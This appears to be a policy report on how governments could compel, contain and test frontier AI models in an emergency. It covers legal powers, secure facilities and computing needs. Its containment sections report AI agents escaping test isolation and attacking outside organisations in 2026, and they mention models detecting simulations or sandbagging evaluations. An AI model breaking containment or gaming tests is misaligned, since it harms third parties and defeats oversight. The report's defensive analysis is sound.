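If a company refuses to cooperate, officials need a legal power to compel it. The American law most often mentioned is the Defense Production Act of 1950. Title I lets the president require companies to accept and prioritise federal contracts for materials and services that national defence needs, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). The government could clearly use it to get computing chips for an urgent test ahead of other customers.

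Section 705 of the act is more relevant to inspections, because it lets officials demand reports and inspect records and premises when needed to administer or enforce the act. Biden's reporting requirements relied on the act, which is some precedent for demanding figures. But as far as is known, no court ruled on whether the act could support those requirements before they ended. A safety inspection would be harder to justify, because officials would have to connect it with the act's purpose of supplying national defence.

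The power to order a halt is even more doubtful. Title I also lets the president allocate scarce materials, services and facilities, and a government lawyer could argue that this includes moving a cluster away from dangerous research. A judge might well reply that Congress passed the law to get things made. Lawfare notes that the act's main powers were designed for steel mills and tank factories, and that their reach over AI depends on what the government demands. Officials also cannot seize the cluster under the act, because Congress let the act's power to requisition property expire in 1953, as Taxpayers for Common Sense recounts.

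The act is also close to expiring. A stopgap funding law that Trump signed on 2 September moved its end date from 30 September to 11 December 2026, according to the text in the Congressional Record (2026). A bill in Congress, H.R. 7688, would extend the act by five years. Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026) predicted that Congress would either settle the year's funding in December or pass another short extension, and described a partial government shutdown as possible. The act has lapsed before, for ten months in 1990–91 and again in October and November 2025.

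A few provisions of the Defense Production Act have no expiry date, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025). One protects companies from damages when they comply with an order. Another gives competitors a defence against antitrust claims when they make joint preparedness plans under its rules. This could be valuable for standby capacity because rival cloud providers could agree how they would all refuse to take over a halted run.

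A court could stop an order under the act within days. Federal judges can issue a temporary restraining order almost immediately and keep it in force for 14 days, or 28 with an extension. In the fourteen-day scenario, one such order could last for the entire response. Courts can also grant longer-lasting injunctions fairly quickly. *When Deft Hands Are Needed* (Business Law Today, 2026) describes how, by April, a district court had found the Pentagon's punitive measures in its dispute with Anthropic unlawful and suspended them.

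### Emergency economic powers

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the president block transactions involving foreign interests after declaring an emergency over a threat from abroad. It would suit a case in which a foreign state stole model weights, since officials could freeze the assets of the thieves and of companies that helped them.

The act is poorly suited to the case of an American company whose own research is moving too fast. A Lawfare analysis of whether the president could make model vetting compulsory dismissed the act "fairly easily". The government might argue that a cluster with foreign investors or foreign-made chips involves a foreign interest, but it would still have to show that the threat itself came substantially from abroad.

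The act also exempts information and informational materials. In September 2020 a federal judge blocked a ban on new TikTok downloads hours before it was due to take effect and nine days after the Commerce Department announced it. The judge thought the ban probably fell within the exemption. A developer would probably make the same argument about its model.

### The June 2026 export-control order

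Export controls are the only one of these American powers that the government has used to restrict a specific frontier model. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from Americans at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone.

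The government used an "is-informed" letter, which privately tells a company that it needs a licence for something that previously did not require one. The Commerce Department has often sent such letters to companies selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* describes the method as familiar but the breadth of this order as unprecedented.

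Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a power to set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets Commerce require a licence when goods or technology might reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that this risk had some factual basis, given the models' reported hacking abilities.

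The law firm is more doubtful about the rest. Commerce had never before treated a model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, it had also told companies that using cloud software remotely was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give Commerce power over remote access, which suggests some legislators thought it did not yet have that power. The rule is also about particular countries, which makes it an odd basis for excluding all foreigners.

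Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order. Challengers have fewer arguments against such an order than against most agency decisions, because the export-control statute exempts Commerce from the usual law on court review. They can still claim, as Legion did, that Commerce exceeded its powers, and a judge who agreed could suspend an order within days. Commerce allowed Mythos 5 back for selected partners on 26 June and, according to Digital Policy Alert, ended the order on 30 June. The order lasted 18 days, longer than the fourteen-day scenario.

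A similar order might considerably slow research inside a company, because the June letter covered foreign employees and frontier developers have many of them. But because the law behind it concerns foreigners, the order would remove only part of the workforce. American staff and AI agents could carry on, and officials would have no assurance that the dangerous work had ended.

Section 3(c) of EO 14409, issued ten days before the export-control letter, states that nothing in "this section" authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new models. The disclaimer covers only section 3, which created the voluntary testing framework, although *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, describes it as applying to the whole order. Section 5 leaves agencies' existing legal powers intact, so a developer cannot rely on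 3(c) to defeat such a letter.

The larger problem is the lack of rules for using this power. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises an essay in which the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein argues that the government has enormous power over frontier AI but no coherent framework for deciding when to use it. Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern, and a company needs those details to propose a narrower fix.

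### The European Union's powers

The European Union has the clearest written powers over general-purpose models, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, it can require a provider to hand over documents and information. If these are insufficient, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can demand access through the model's API or other technical means, including source code. Under Article 93, it can require a provider to reduce a serious risk, restrict the model's availability on the EU market, or withdraw it.

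If a provider refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $50 billion, the maximum would be $1.5 billion.

It is uncertain whether these powers cover the made-up case. The act does not generally apply to research and development before a model goes on the market, and its preamble excludes some models that companies use only for internal processes. The Commission could argue that a provider's duty to assess systemic risks begins during development, at least for a model the provider intends to sell in Europe. A developer that never planned to release the model would have a strong counterargument.

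None of the three articles lets officials enter a data centre. EU product-safety law gives regulators some powers of on-site inspection, but these cover products on the market, not a training run in Texas. If the developer ignored a request to pause the run, the Commission's strongest response would be to fine the developer and remove its products from Europe. This serious commercial threat might work, but European officials could not independently confirm that the run had stopped.

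The procedure is also slow for an emergency. The Commission has to consult a board of member states before an evaluation and hear the provider before imposing a fine. A provider can challenge a decision in the EU's General Court, but this does not automatically suspend it. In urgent cases, the court's president can suspend the decision within days if the provider shows a plausible case and a risk of serious, irreparable harm. A company facing only financial losses usually finds it hard to show such harm, so a European order might be more likely than an American one to stay in force for its first two weeks.

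### Orders drafted in advance

Lawyers can do most of the work on these orders before an emergency. A useful draft contains the legal basis, the company's deadline, the route of appeal and the conditions for lifting the order, with blanks for the company, the site and the evidence. It should come with a partly written sworn statement for the court in which a technical expert explains why the danger is urgent. Officials also need to agree in advance what classified evidence they can show to a judge and to the company's lawyers.

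The table matches draft orders to the illustrative ladder, leaving out routine monitoring, which needs none.

| Rung | Draft order | Best US basis | Best EU basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closer reporting | Demand for figures on AI use in research | Defense Production Act, while in force | Article 91, if the act covers the model |
| Urgent testing | Demand for access to the model | Arguable under the Defense Production Act | Article 92, with the same condition |
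| On-site verification | Entry, preservation of logs and questioning of staff, with a warrant application | Section 705 of the Defense Production Act, untested for this purpose | None in Articles 91 to 93 |
| Restriction on users | Suspension of access to a named model | Export controls, with disputed reach | Article 93 |
| Halt of an internal run | Stop a named job and similar work | None that is clear | Doubtful under Article 93 |

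The halt order is the hardest to word, because it must also stop similar work without closing the company. A workable draft might name the job, forbid any other run that uses the same training method above a stated amount of computing, and limit the number of AI agents doing research. It should exempt customer services and safety work. Narrow wording helps in court and gives fewer outsiders a reason to sue, as Legion did.

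Drafting an order in advance could also make it fairer to the company. A draft that a lawyer had reviewed without time pressure would at least have included a space for the reasons that the June letter left out.

Congress would have to pass a law to give on-site verification and halts a firm legal basis, because drafting an order does not create the power to issue it. Legislators could use the drafts to see exactly which powers are missing. Until Congress acts, someone has to keep the drafts up to date. For example, an order that relied on the Defense Production Act in October would need a different legal basis on 12 December if Congress let the act lapse.

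## Secure facilities for testing dangerous models

A developer that agrees or is ordered to hand over a model will reasonably ask where the government plans to run it. The site must keep secrets from leaking, because testers may judge the model's answers against intelligence reports or knowledge of weapons design. It must also prevent theft of the weights and contain the model, so that nothing it does during a test affects computers elsewhere. Governments have protected secrets inside buildings for generations, but they have very little experience of containing software that can hack.

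### Why a classified room is not enough

American officials handle the most tightly controlled intelligence in a sensitive compartmented information facility (SCIF), a room or building with soundproofing, alarms and controlled entry. Visitors leave their phones outside. A government security official must accredit the facility by inspecting it and certifying that it meets common standards. The computers inside need a separate approval, called an authorisation to operate, from an official who accepts responsibility for the remaining risk. Without approved computers, a SCIF is useful mainly for meetings and paper files.

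These rules are good at keeping secrets in, but they protect model weights less well because cleared people come and go every day and weights are easy to carry. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte and fits on a drive smaller than a phone. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor with a Top Secret clearance, took a huge collection of files from the National Security Agency (NSA). Guarding weights against someone in his position takes extra measures, such as requiring two people for every copy and limiting how much data can leave the machine in an hour. RAND's 2024 study *Securing AI Model Weights* defines five levels of protection and reserves the highest for defences that could withstand a top-priority operation by the most capable states.

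A classified network has no direct connection to the internet, but it links many computers that hold the government's most sensitive files. A model with strong hacking skills that escaped containment might do more damage there than on the public internet. The test machines therefore need their own network, cut off from both the internet and other classified systems. Test logs can leave through a one-way device that physically cannot carry data back in.

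### Containment failures in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability. METR reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. The agents could reach both one another and the outside world, so containment failed in two ways.

At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations going back to April, according to the Anadolu Agency. A configuration error also caused the incident at Irregular, a specialist in testing AI models' security, so hiring a specialist does not guarantee containment. Stanciuc noted that the White House finished its voluntary framework for testing hacking skills weeks after rogue agents breached companies.

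Configuration errors are mundane, and routine checks can catch them. An engineer can try to reach outside systems from inside the test environment before each test and after every change to the setup. These checks matter most in hacking tests, where the model's task is to attack a target. If a configuration error gives the model internet access, it may treat a real company as part of the exercise.

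Staff at a government site would make configuration errors too. If one setup in every 100 left the model a way out, the chance of this happening at least once in 40 evaluations, roughly the number CAISI had completed by May, would be about 33 per cent. Adding a second barrier with the same failure rate, but unrelated causes of failure, would cut that to about 0.4 per cent. The second barrier could be as simple as a building with no internet cable, which a government laboratory can arrange more easily than a technology company.

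A model without internet access, however, cannot look up instructions or download tools, so an isolated test may underestimate what it could do in normal use. Engineers can build a simulated internet with copies of websites and invented companies, but a capable model may detect the simulation and behave differently. Officials should usually treat a score from an isolated test as a minimum estimate of the model's abilities.

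### Bringing a frontier model into a classified site

The best-documented example of hosting a frontier model is at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico, which designs nuclear weapons. On 30 January 2025, the laboratory announced an agreement with OpenAI to install a model on its Venado supercomputer. It planned to move Venado to a classified network and share it with researchers from two other weapons laboratories, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia.

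The agreement comes first, and one that named a single model could go out of date within months. OpenAI and Microsoft agreed to install "o1 or another o-series model", and by August the laboratory was running the newer o3. An emergency agreement could also cover several sites. When the three weapons laboratories jointly trained a model, they put their rules on handling data and transferring weights into one memorandum, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Three National Security Laboratories, One AI Model*. A similar memorandum for developers' models would let officials switch laboratories if one was busy.

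The weights then have to reach the site. Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* recounts that an OpenAI representative travelled to Los Alamos with armed security in May 2025, carrying the weights in locked metal briefcases. Another option is a cloud service that the government has already approved for secret work. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reports that Anthropic used its partnership with Amazon Web Services to prepare Claude for government use, and that it believed its nuclear tests were the first use of a frontier model in a top-secret environment.

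Officials could also leave the weights in the developer's data centre and send questions over an encrypted link. This avoids copying the weights again, but any secrets in the questions would end up on the company's machines, which would then need accreditation as well.

A secure facility also needs approved hardware. Los Alamos did not have to buy a machine for the project because Venado already had 2,560 of Nvidia's Grace Hopper chips, but the lab did have to move Venado to the classified network. Such a move is hard to reverse because storage that has held classified data cannot normally go back to ordinary use. A developer that lends equipment for an emergency test will therefore probably not get its drives back.

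The site also needs staff from the model's developer who hold security clearances. Engadget's *OpenAI partners with US National Laboratories on research and nuclear weapon safety* reported that OpenAI promised its cleared researchers would review how the laboratories used the model and advise on safety. Cleared engineers can also help if the model crashes during a classified test. An engineer without a clearance cannot look at the screen, so the testers have to describe the fault without revealing what they asked.

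Testers then install the test harness, the software that gives the model its tasks, records what it does and scores the results. An isolated classified machine can't download missing software, so someone has to bring it in, scan it and get it approved, which takes much longer. Security officials can approve a harness months ahead, provided that the testers also bring in updates as models change.

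The last step is releasing the results. A trained official has to decide which findings can leave the site and remove anything that would reveal a secret. If nobody has planned for this, a team could finish testing in five days and then be unable to tell the developer what to fix.

Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced on 28 August that o3 was running on the classified machine, 210 days after announcing the agreement. The weights arrived about halfway through that period, after three to four months. Vox reports that researchers first used the model for a wide range of science and that the machine moved to the secure network only in August, so some of the delay was deliberate. The same steps could therefore have taken less time, at least for a laboratory that already owned a suitable supercomputer.

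At a site with suitable hardware, the longest step is probably getting security clearances for staff. An initial Top Secret clearance takes 206 days on average, almost as long as the whole Los Alamos project. A site without suitable hardware would probably wait longest for the machine and its approval. In July 2026, the National Nuclear Security Administration, which runs the weapons laboratories, was still presenting plans for two more supercomputers at Los Alamos, Mission and Vision (NNSA, 2026).

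In the fourteen-day scenario, officials could plausibly move the weights, install an approved harness and run the tests after a warning, but they would need the agreement, hardware and cleared staff beforehand.

### What existed in late 2026

The Los Alamos project gives scientists a finished commercial model, running on the Venado supercomputer, for research such as studying how plutonium ages. The laboratory has not described Venado as a place to test dangerous unreleased models. The project does show that a developer will allow its model's weights to be kept in a government facility, which was not a safe assumption in 2024.

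The nuclear work of Anthropic and NNSA is closer to the testing an emergency would need. In April 2024, NNSA began testing whether Claude 3 Sonnet would reveal dangerous nuclear information, and it later tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic did not disclose the findings. After a year of tests, NNSA gave the company a list of signs that distinguish a worrying conversation about nuclear weapons from a harmless one about energy or medicine. It wrote the list at a classification level that let Anthropic's staff see it.

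Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, a program that flags suspicious conversations, and announced it in August 2025 (Axios, *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats*, 2025). In tests on invented conversations, the classifier caught 94.8 per cent of the harmful ones and raised no false alarms. Anthropic described the information gap between a secretive agency and a private company as the hardest part of the project. NNSA could not share its secrets and Anthropic could not share its users' conversations, so they relied on invented conversations.

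The project took 16 months from the first tests to the announcement, which is far too long for an emergency. Its main value for standby capacity is that NNSA and Anthropic have already worked out how to turn a classified finding into something a company can act on. They could reuse the method for other weapons, and would probably be much faster the second time.

When the first tests became public, it was uncertain whether the nuclear work would survive a change of president. *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Biden, 2024) called for AI safety tests in classified settings. President Trump's NSPM-11 rescinded that memorandum, but the nuclear work continued.

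The Commerce Department set up CAISI's TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security) in November 2024 with members from the Defense Department, the Energy Department and ten of its laboratories, the Department of Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health. The taskforce has no building of its own, but several members work for agencies with secure laboratories. The government has not published how many evaluators it could call on in a given week.

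The NSA set up its AI Security Center in 2023. According to Horizon, the center works with CAISI on evaluations and supplies expertise for a study of how to run commercial models safely on the most highly classified systems. NSPM-11 also gave the NSA and the Director of National Intelligence until 3 October 2026 to submit standard methods for testing AI in national security work, to be published only "where appropriate". Common methods would make it much easier for one agency's testers to take over from another's.

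Under EO 14409, the NSA's director also decides which models qualify as covered frontier models, after consulting other officials. The White House told the Treasury, the NSA and the main civilian cybersecurity agency to develop a classified benchmark that measures how well a model can hack, and to set the threshold for qualifying. The government may share its assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a company has no guarantee of learning why its model passed the threshold.

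*The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August the White House would not disclose when companies would start using the voluntary testing framework. By early September OpenAI had submitted Astra for review, and CBS News quoted Sam Altman calling the process "productive". This suggests that the arrangements work when a company is willing. Neither the government nor the company has to publish the results or confirm that a review took place, so outsiders cannot tell how many models the government has tested or how long each review took.

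NSPM-11 also mentions an AI test range, where agencies could test models in realistic but controlled conditions. The White House asked officials for a plan, due by 3 September 2026, to give national security agencies enough computing power, and said the plan "should include" high-security facilities and the range. Both depend on funding from Congress. By late 2026 the range had no publicly announced site, size or opening date.

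The range's purpose may also be narrower than an emergency would require. Nguyen and Horowitz's *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* describes the range as one part of an effort to check AI that national security agencies buy and use. A developer's internal research model is not for sale to the Pentagon, so it may fall outside that effort. A range with an isolated network and a simulated internet could still test such a model if its managers had the authority to interrupt their normal schedule.

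The British government has published less about its secure facilities than about its testing software. UK AISI's test harness, Inspect, can run a model's programs inside isolated environments. UK AISI released it as open-source code in 2024, so any government can examine the code and approve a version before an emergency. When the government renamed the institute in February 2025, it announced that the institute would work with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, which has long experience with chemical and biological weapons. The government has not said publicly how large a model the two could test in a classified setting.

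### Government sites, company premises and contractors

No type of site is best at all three jobs. The table gives rough ratings.

| Site | Keeping secrets in | Protecting the weights | Containing the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classified room | Strong | Weak against insiders | Weak if its computers share a classified network |
| Approved classified cloud | Strong | Fairly strong, but adds a copy | Good only with a separate test network |
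| National laboratory | Strong, with weapons experts on site | Fairly strong, but adds a copy | Potentially strong if staff disconnect the test machines |
| Developer's premises | Usually weak | As good as the company's normal security, with no extra copy | Uneven, as the July incidents showed |
| Contractor's laboratory | Depends on accreditation | Adds a copy unless the contractor uses a link | Uneven, as Irregular's case showed |

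The choice of site should depend mainly on which secrets the test requires. Tests of nuclear knowledge belong at a government site, because only people who know how weapons work can tell whether a model's answer is accurate enough to be dangerous. Most tests of research automation need no secret knowledge. In the made-up case, officials want to know how much the model speeds up the company's own research, and a model at Los Alamos would be cut off from the company's code, data and experiments. Testing it on the company's premises would be quicker and more informative.

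The developer would then control the machines, and OpenAI and Anthropic both failed to contain models in 2026. Government testers can reduce this problem by bringing their own test harness and having one of their engineers check the isolation before each run. If the results suggest a danger that testers can assess only with classified knowledge, such as help with a nuclear weapon, they can move the model to a laboratory. Officials should arrange both sites in advance, since the first week's findings may change which one they need.

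Contractors can add staff and ideas when government teams are busy. In October 2026 Scale, a company that supplies data and tests to AI developers, published DualChem, a 600-question chemistry benchmark it made with CAISSI. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) explains that the benchmark should help agencies judge the risks of models in chemistry. Scale does not share the questions with developers. But building a good test requires much less trust than holding a dangerous model, and a company that sells services to developers has a conflict of interest when judging them.

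Federally funded research centres avoid much of that conflict of interest because their funding terms restrict outside work, so they do not depend on money from the developers they would assess. The Federation of American Scientists proposes MITRE, the Institute for Defense Analyses, MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute as independent assessors. These centres already have secure facilities, technical staff and defence contracts. They may be the best available backup to the national laboratories, although they would still need enough suitable computing.

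There is also disagreement about which agency should run the tests. Horizon reports that OpenAI and others in the industry have argued for a civilian body. Companies may well be more open with testers who do not also spy and conduct cyber operations, but an intelligence agency knows more about real attackers. A civilian team working inside an NSA or Energy Department facility could have some of both advantages, and the TRAINS Taskforce already provides a way to arrange that.

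### Does classification hide mistakes?

Testing in secret makes errors harder to find. Under EO 14409, the NSA both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it. The Federation of American Scientists objects that nobody outside the process has both the expertise and the access to catch mistakes. Secrecy also excludes capable reviewers, including the many AI researchers who are not US citizens. *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026) reported in September that the secrecy had led to a lawsuit and that the advocacy group Protect Democracy had strongly criticised the framework.

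Anthropic's nuclear classifier illustrates what publication can add. Anthropic reported that the classifier was right 96.2 per cent of the time overall, detected 94.8 per cent of harmful conversations and raised no false alarms. Together, these figures imply that about 73 per cent of the test conversations were harmful. If there were 300 conversations (Anthropic says only "hundreds"), about 80 were harmless. Finding no false alarms in 80 conversations is statistically compatible with a false-alarm rate of almost 4 per cent, or tens of thousands of false alarms in a million harmless conversations.

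An outsider can work this out from three published numbers without seeing any nuclear secrets. The classifier did raise false alarms in real use, flagging some conversations about events in the Middle East that Anthropic later judged harmless. A similar weakness in a secret benchmark could last for years if everyone allowed to see its results had also helped write it.

There are still good reasons for some secrecy. A list of the nuclear questions that a model answered correctly would help someone build a weapon. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* adds that early knowledge of a model's hacking skills could have strategic value, so a government would want to keep it private. Semafor also suspects that the framework contains little to hide yet, because nobody knows how to certify a model as safe. If so, the case for independent review is stronger, because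 outside researchers are probably more likely than a small secret group to improve an immature science.

*Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) proposes a compromise modeled on export controls. For decades, the US government published the thresholds at which its rules applied, such as the length of an encryption key, while keeping its methods of assessment secret. It could do the same with AI by publishing the capabilities or amount of computing that trigger a review. It could also publish error rates, the number of models tested and the time each test took, none of which would help an attacker much.

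For the parts that must stay secret, a second cleared team could repeat a sample of the tests without seeing the first team's results. The research centres that the Federation of American Scientists names could do this now, and a disagreement between the teams would at least alert officials to a possible error. Technology may eventually let more people take part. In March 2026, CAISI began working with OpenMined, a nonprofit, on ways to evaluate a model while keeping data confidential (Edwards, 2026, *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*). If those methods prove reliable, a government could run secret questions on a developer's model without either side revealing its secrets to the other, though someone would still have to contain the model during the test.

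## Government-controlled computing for tests and emergency safety work

A secure laboratory can run a frontier model only if it has enough suitable chips. Developers have far more chips than any government testing body, and in an emergency they may lend some free of charge. Officials could sensibly accept that offer for most tests, but they need their own computing for secret work, when they doubt the developer's account, and when the developer can't or won't help.

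### Why the developer's servers may not be enough

When testers work on a developer's machines, the developer chooses which version of the model to load. A company that wanted a reassuring result could load a weaker checkpoint, and the testers might not notice. Testers with a copy of the weights on government chips know which file they are testing and can repeat a surprising result without asking permission. They still have to confirm that the file matches the model the company is using. An inspector can do this with a digital fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, by computing it on the company's cluster and comparing it with the fingerprint of the government's copy.

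Secrecy is a simpler reason, since classified test questions can't go onto ordinary company servers. The test plan may also need protection from the model being tested, if copies of that model help run the company's cluster and can read the engineers' files there.

Government computing also lets work continue if the developer's systems fail. If intruders or the company's own AI agents compromise its network, engineers may have to shut down much of the cluster when officials want to run tests on it. Spare government chips would be very useful then, because the developer would probably be glad to send the model's weights. They would be much less useful if the developer refused to cooperate, since the weights are its most valuable file and a company that won't lend its servers is unlikely to hand them over.

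US national security agencies run on AI infrastructure they do not own, according to a Council on Foreign Relations analysis of NSPM-11 by Vinh Nguyen, the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer. In the memorandum, the White House told agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can disable or degrade an AI system their missions depend on. This protects the systems agencies use every day, but it does not give them the computing to test a model they have never bought.

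### What emergency safety work involves

Emergency safety work is technical work that helps officials understand a dangerous model and reduce the harm it could do. It includes reproducing the results a developer claims, testing proposed fixes, and finding and repairing flaws in other people's software.

To check a developer's claim, testers rerun its experiment with the same settings, then vary them to see whether the result holds. For example, if a company reports that its model fails at most research tasks, testers might give the model more time and better tools before accepting the claim.

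To test a fix, testers attack the model before and after the change. They also need new questions, because a model that has stopped misbehaving in the original test may only have learned to recognise that test. UK AISI could not properly test the final configuration of GPT-5.5, which shows why a government might want to run the repaired version of a model itself.

The third job becomes urgent if thieves steal a model that is very good at hacking. Officials could use their own copy to search the software of hospitals, banks and power companies for the flaws the thieves would find, and to draft repairs. This work could easily need more computing than testing the model did.

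### How much computing a test needs

A model's weights must fit in the chips' memory. A model with 1.05 trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 1,050 gigabytes. A server with eight 141-gigabyte chips has 1,128 gigabytes, which leaves only 78 gigabytes free.

The model needs free memory for the text of each task it is working on. Assuming a long task takes 10 gigabytes, one server can handle seven tasks at a time. Two servers working together have 1,206 gigabytes free after loading one copy of the model, enough for 120 tasks. Doubling the hardware therefore increases the number of simultaneous tasks about seventeenfold, so buying only the minimum would be poor value.

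The size of a test campaign follows from a simple formula:

server-seconds = number of tasks × attempts per task × tokens per attempt ÷ tokens per second per server

A token is a fragment of text, often about three-quarters of an English word. The figures below are assumptions for a thorough test of whether a model can do AI research.

| Quantity | Assumed value |
|---|---|
| Tasks | 200 |
| Attempts per task | 10 |
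| Tokens written per attempt | 1 million |
| Tokens written per second per server, across all its tasks | 1,000 |
| Time available | 2 days |

The model would write 2 billion tokens, which would take 2 million server-seconds, or about 23 days on one server. Twelve servers working in pairs, with 96 chips in total, could finish in two days. The fourteen-day scenario allows five days for testing, which would leave time to repeat any tests with odd results.

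In METR's 2024 RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, agents wrote about 500,000 tokens in an average eight-hour attempt. The assumption of 1 million is therefore reasonable, though perhaps low for newer models that write more. The agents also read about 29 million tokens per attempt, because an agent rereads its earlier work each time it acts. Servers can store the results of most of that reading instead of repeating it. If they stored none of it and read 10,000 tokens a second, the campaign would take about 90 server-days and need 46 servers to finish on time.

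Research tasks need more chips than ordinary question-and-answer tests because the agent runs its own experiments. If each attempt used two chips for eight hours, 2,000 attempts would take 32,000 chip-hours, or about 667 chips running for two days. The whole campaign would then need about 760 chips, most of them for the model's experiments. In this hypothetical case, a government that counted only the chips needed to hold the model's weights would badly underestimate its needs.

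Still, the campaign would be cheap. At the earlier assumed price of $3 per chip-hour, using 760 chips for two days would cost about $110,000. At METR's reported cost of $123 per attempt, which covered the commercial price of the tokens, 2,000 attempts would cost $246,000. Either sum is far less than an unnecessary halt would cost, so the difficulty is getting hundreds of chips at two days' notice.

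If officials had the model search 10,000 important programs for software flaws, with 20 attempts at each and the same number of tokens per attempt, it would write 200 billion tokens, a hundred times as many as in the test. Finishing in two weeks would take 166 servers, or about 1,300 chips, and cost roughly $1.3 million. People would also have to check and install the repairs, which would probably take longer than finding the flaws.

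### Why training needs far more

Training a large model takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token of training text. Many large models use only some of their parameters for any given token. If the example model used 100 billion parameters per token and trained on 20 trillion tokens, training would take about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations.

A chip that achieved 400 trillion useful operations a second would take more than 8 million hours to do this work. That is around 230 times the computing used in the whole test campaign. The 760 chips that finished the campaign in two days would need about 15 months. Frontier developers' largest runs are probably much bigger than this example. A government can therefore test frontier models with far less computing than it would need to build one.

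Fine-tuning falls in between. A common method that adjusts every parameter takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter instead of one, so just holding the model during training would take 15 of the 141-gigabyte servers. Testers can often use a method that needs less memory because it trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. This should usually be enough to check for sandbagging.

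### Four ways to have computing ready

The table compares four ways to make 800 chips available, slightly more than the research test needs. The activation times are estimates that assume signed agreements and a rehearsed team, except in the last row.

| Arrangement | Approximate cost | Activation time | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dedicated classified cluster | $32 million to buy at an assumed $40,000 per chip, plus power, staff and security | Hours | Takes a year or more to build, then ages |
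| Priority rights on a public supercomputer | Little until used, then about $110,000 per test | One to three days | Usually unsuitable for classified work |
| Reserved commercial cloud | About $21 million a year at $3 per chip-hour | Hours | The provider may have a stake in the developer or compete with it |
| Order that commandeers capacity | Nothing in advance, then payment and legal costs | Days to weeks, longer if a court intervenes | Officials may get chips without the right security or software |

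A dedicated cluster is the most dependable choice for secret work, because testers control who uses it. Reserved cloud capacity is easier to update, and the provider handles broken hardware. A long contract would probably cost less than $3 per chip-hour, but the government would pay for every idle hour unless the provider could rent the chips to others.

Commandeering chips under the Defense Production Act makes sense as a backup for large jobs like the software search, since no government is likely to keep enough chips idle for every emergency. But a commandeered cluster would still hold other customers' data and lack an isolated test network, so officials would have to prepare it before loading a dangerous model.

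For tests that don't involve secrets, priority rights look like the best value. They rely on pre-emption, which means interrupting one user's job to make way for another's. The scheduling software signals the running jobs, which save checkpoints and stop. Staff then wipe the memory and local drives of the machines, isolate the machines from the rest of the network and load the model. Copying 1,050 gigabytes takes about 14 minutes over a 10-gigabit-per-second link, so the wiping and isolation would probably take longer than the transfer.

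Other users lose little work to pre-emption if their jobs save checkpoints often. A job that does so every hour loses half an hour of work on average when interrupted. Across 800 chips, that is 400 chip-hours, worth about $1,200. The researchers would also face a two-day delay, and some would be angry about it, especially before a deadline, so the pre-emption rule should be in their contracts from the start.

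The response to COVID-19 offers a partial precedent. In March 2020, US agencies, laboratories, universities and companies formed a consortium that gave pandemic researchers free time on their supercomputers. In 2021, a federal working group published a blueprint for a National Strategic Computing Reserve, which would keep similar agreements and experts ready between emergencies. The reserve doesn't appear to have gone much beyond the blueprint. AI tests would also be harder to run safely than the consortium's simulations of virus proteins, because an AI model might attack the computers it runs on.

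Any of these arrangements can fail if the reserve machines are incompatible with a developer's model. Google trains its models on chips of its own design, and Anthropic uses chips from several makers. Moving a model to a different kind of chip can take engineers weeks, and mistakes can change the model's answers. To find these problems before an emergency, officials would have to load each developer's model on the reserve machines, and do so again whenever the developer substantially changed its software.

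### American machines and the Genesis Mission

Gil is now the Energy Department's under secretary for science and directs the Genesis Mission, a programme that President Trump created in November 2025 to speed up scientific research with AI. The US government is acquiring new AI computing mainly through this programme, and the department's laboratories operate the machines.

The first major addition is Lux, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee. The department and the chipmaker AMD are developing it as one of two machines in a $1 billion deal, according to *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers* (Roach, 2026). Lux first appeared in the world ranking of supercomputers, in 14th place, 385 days after the Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility (2025) announced it on 27 October 2025. Even a favoured project with an industrial partner and an existing site took more than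 a year, which is a fair minimum for the lead time of a new government cluster.

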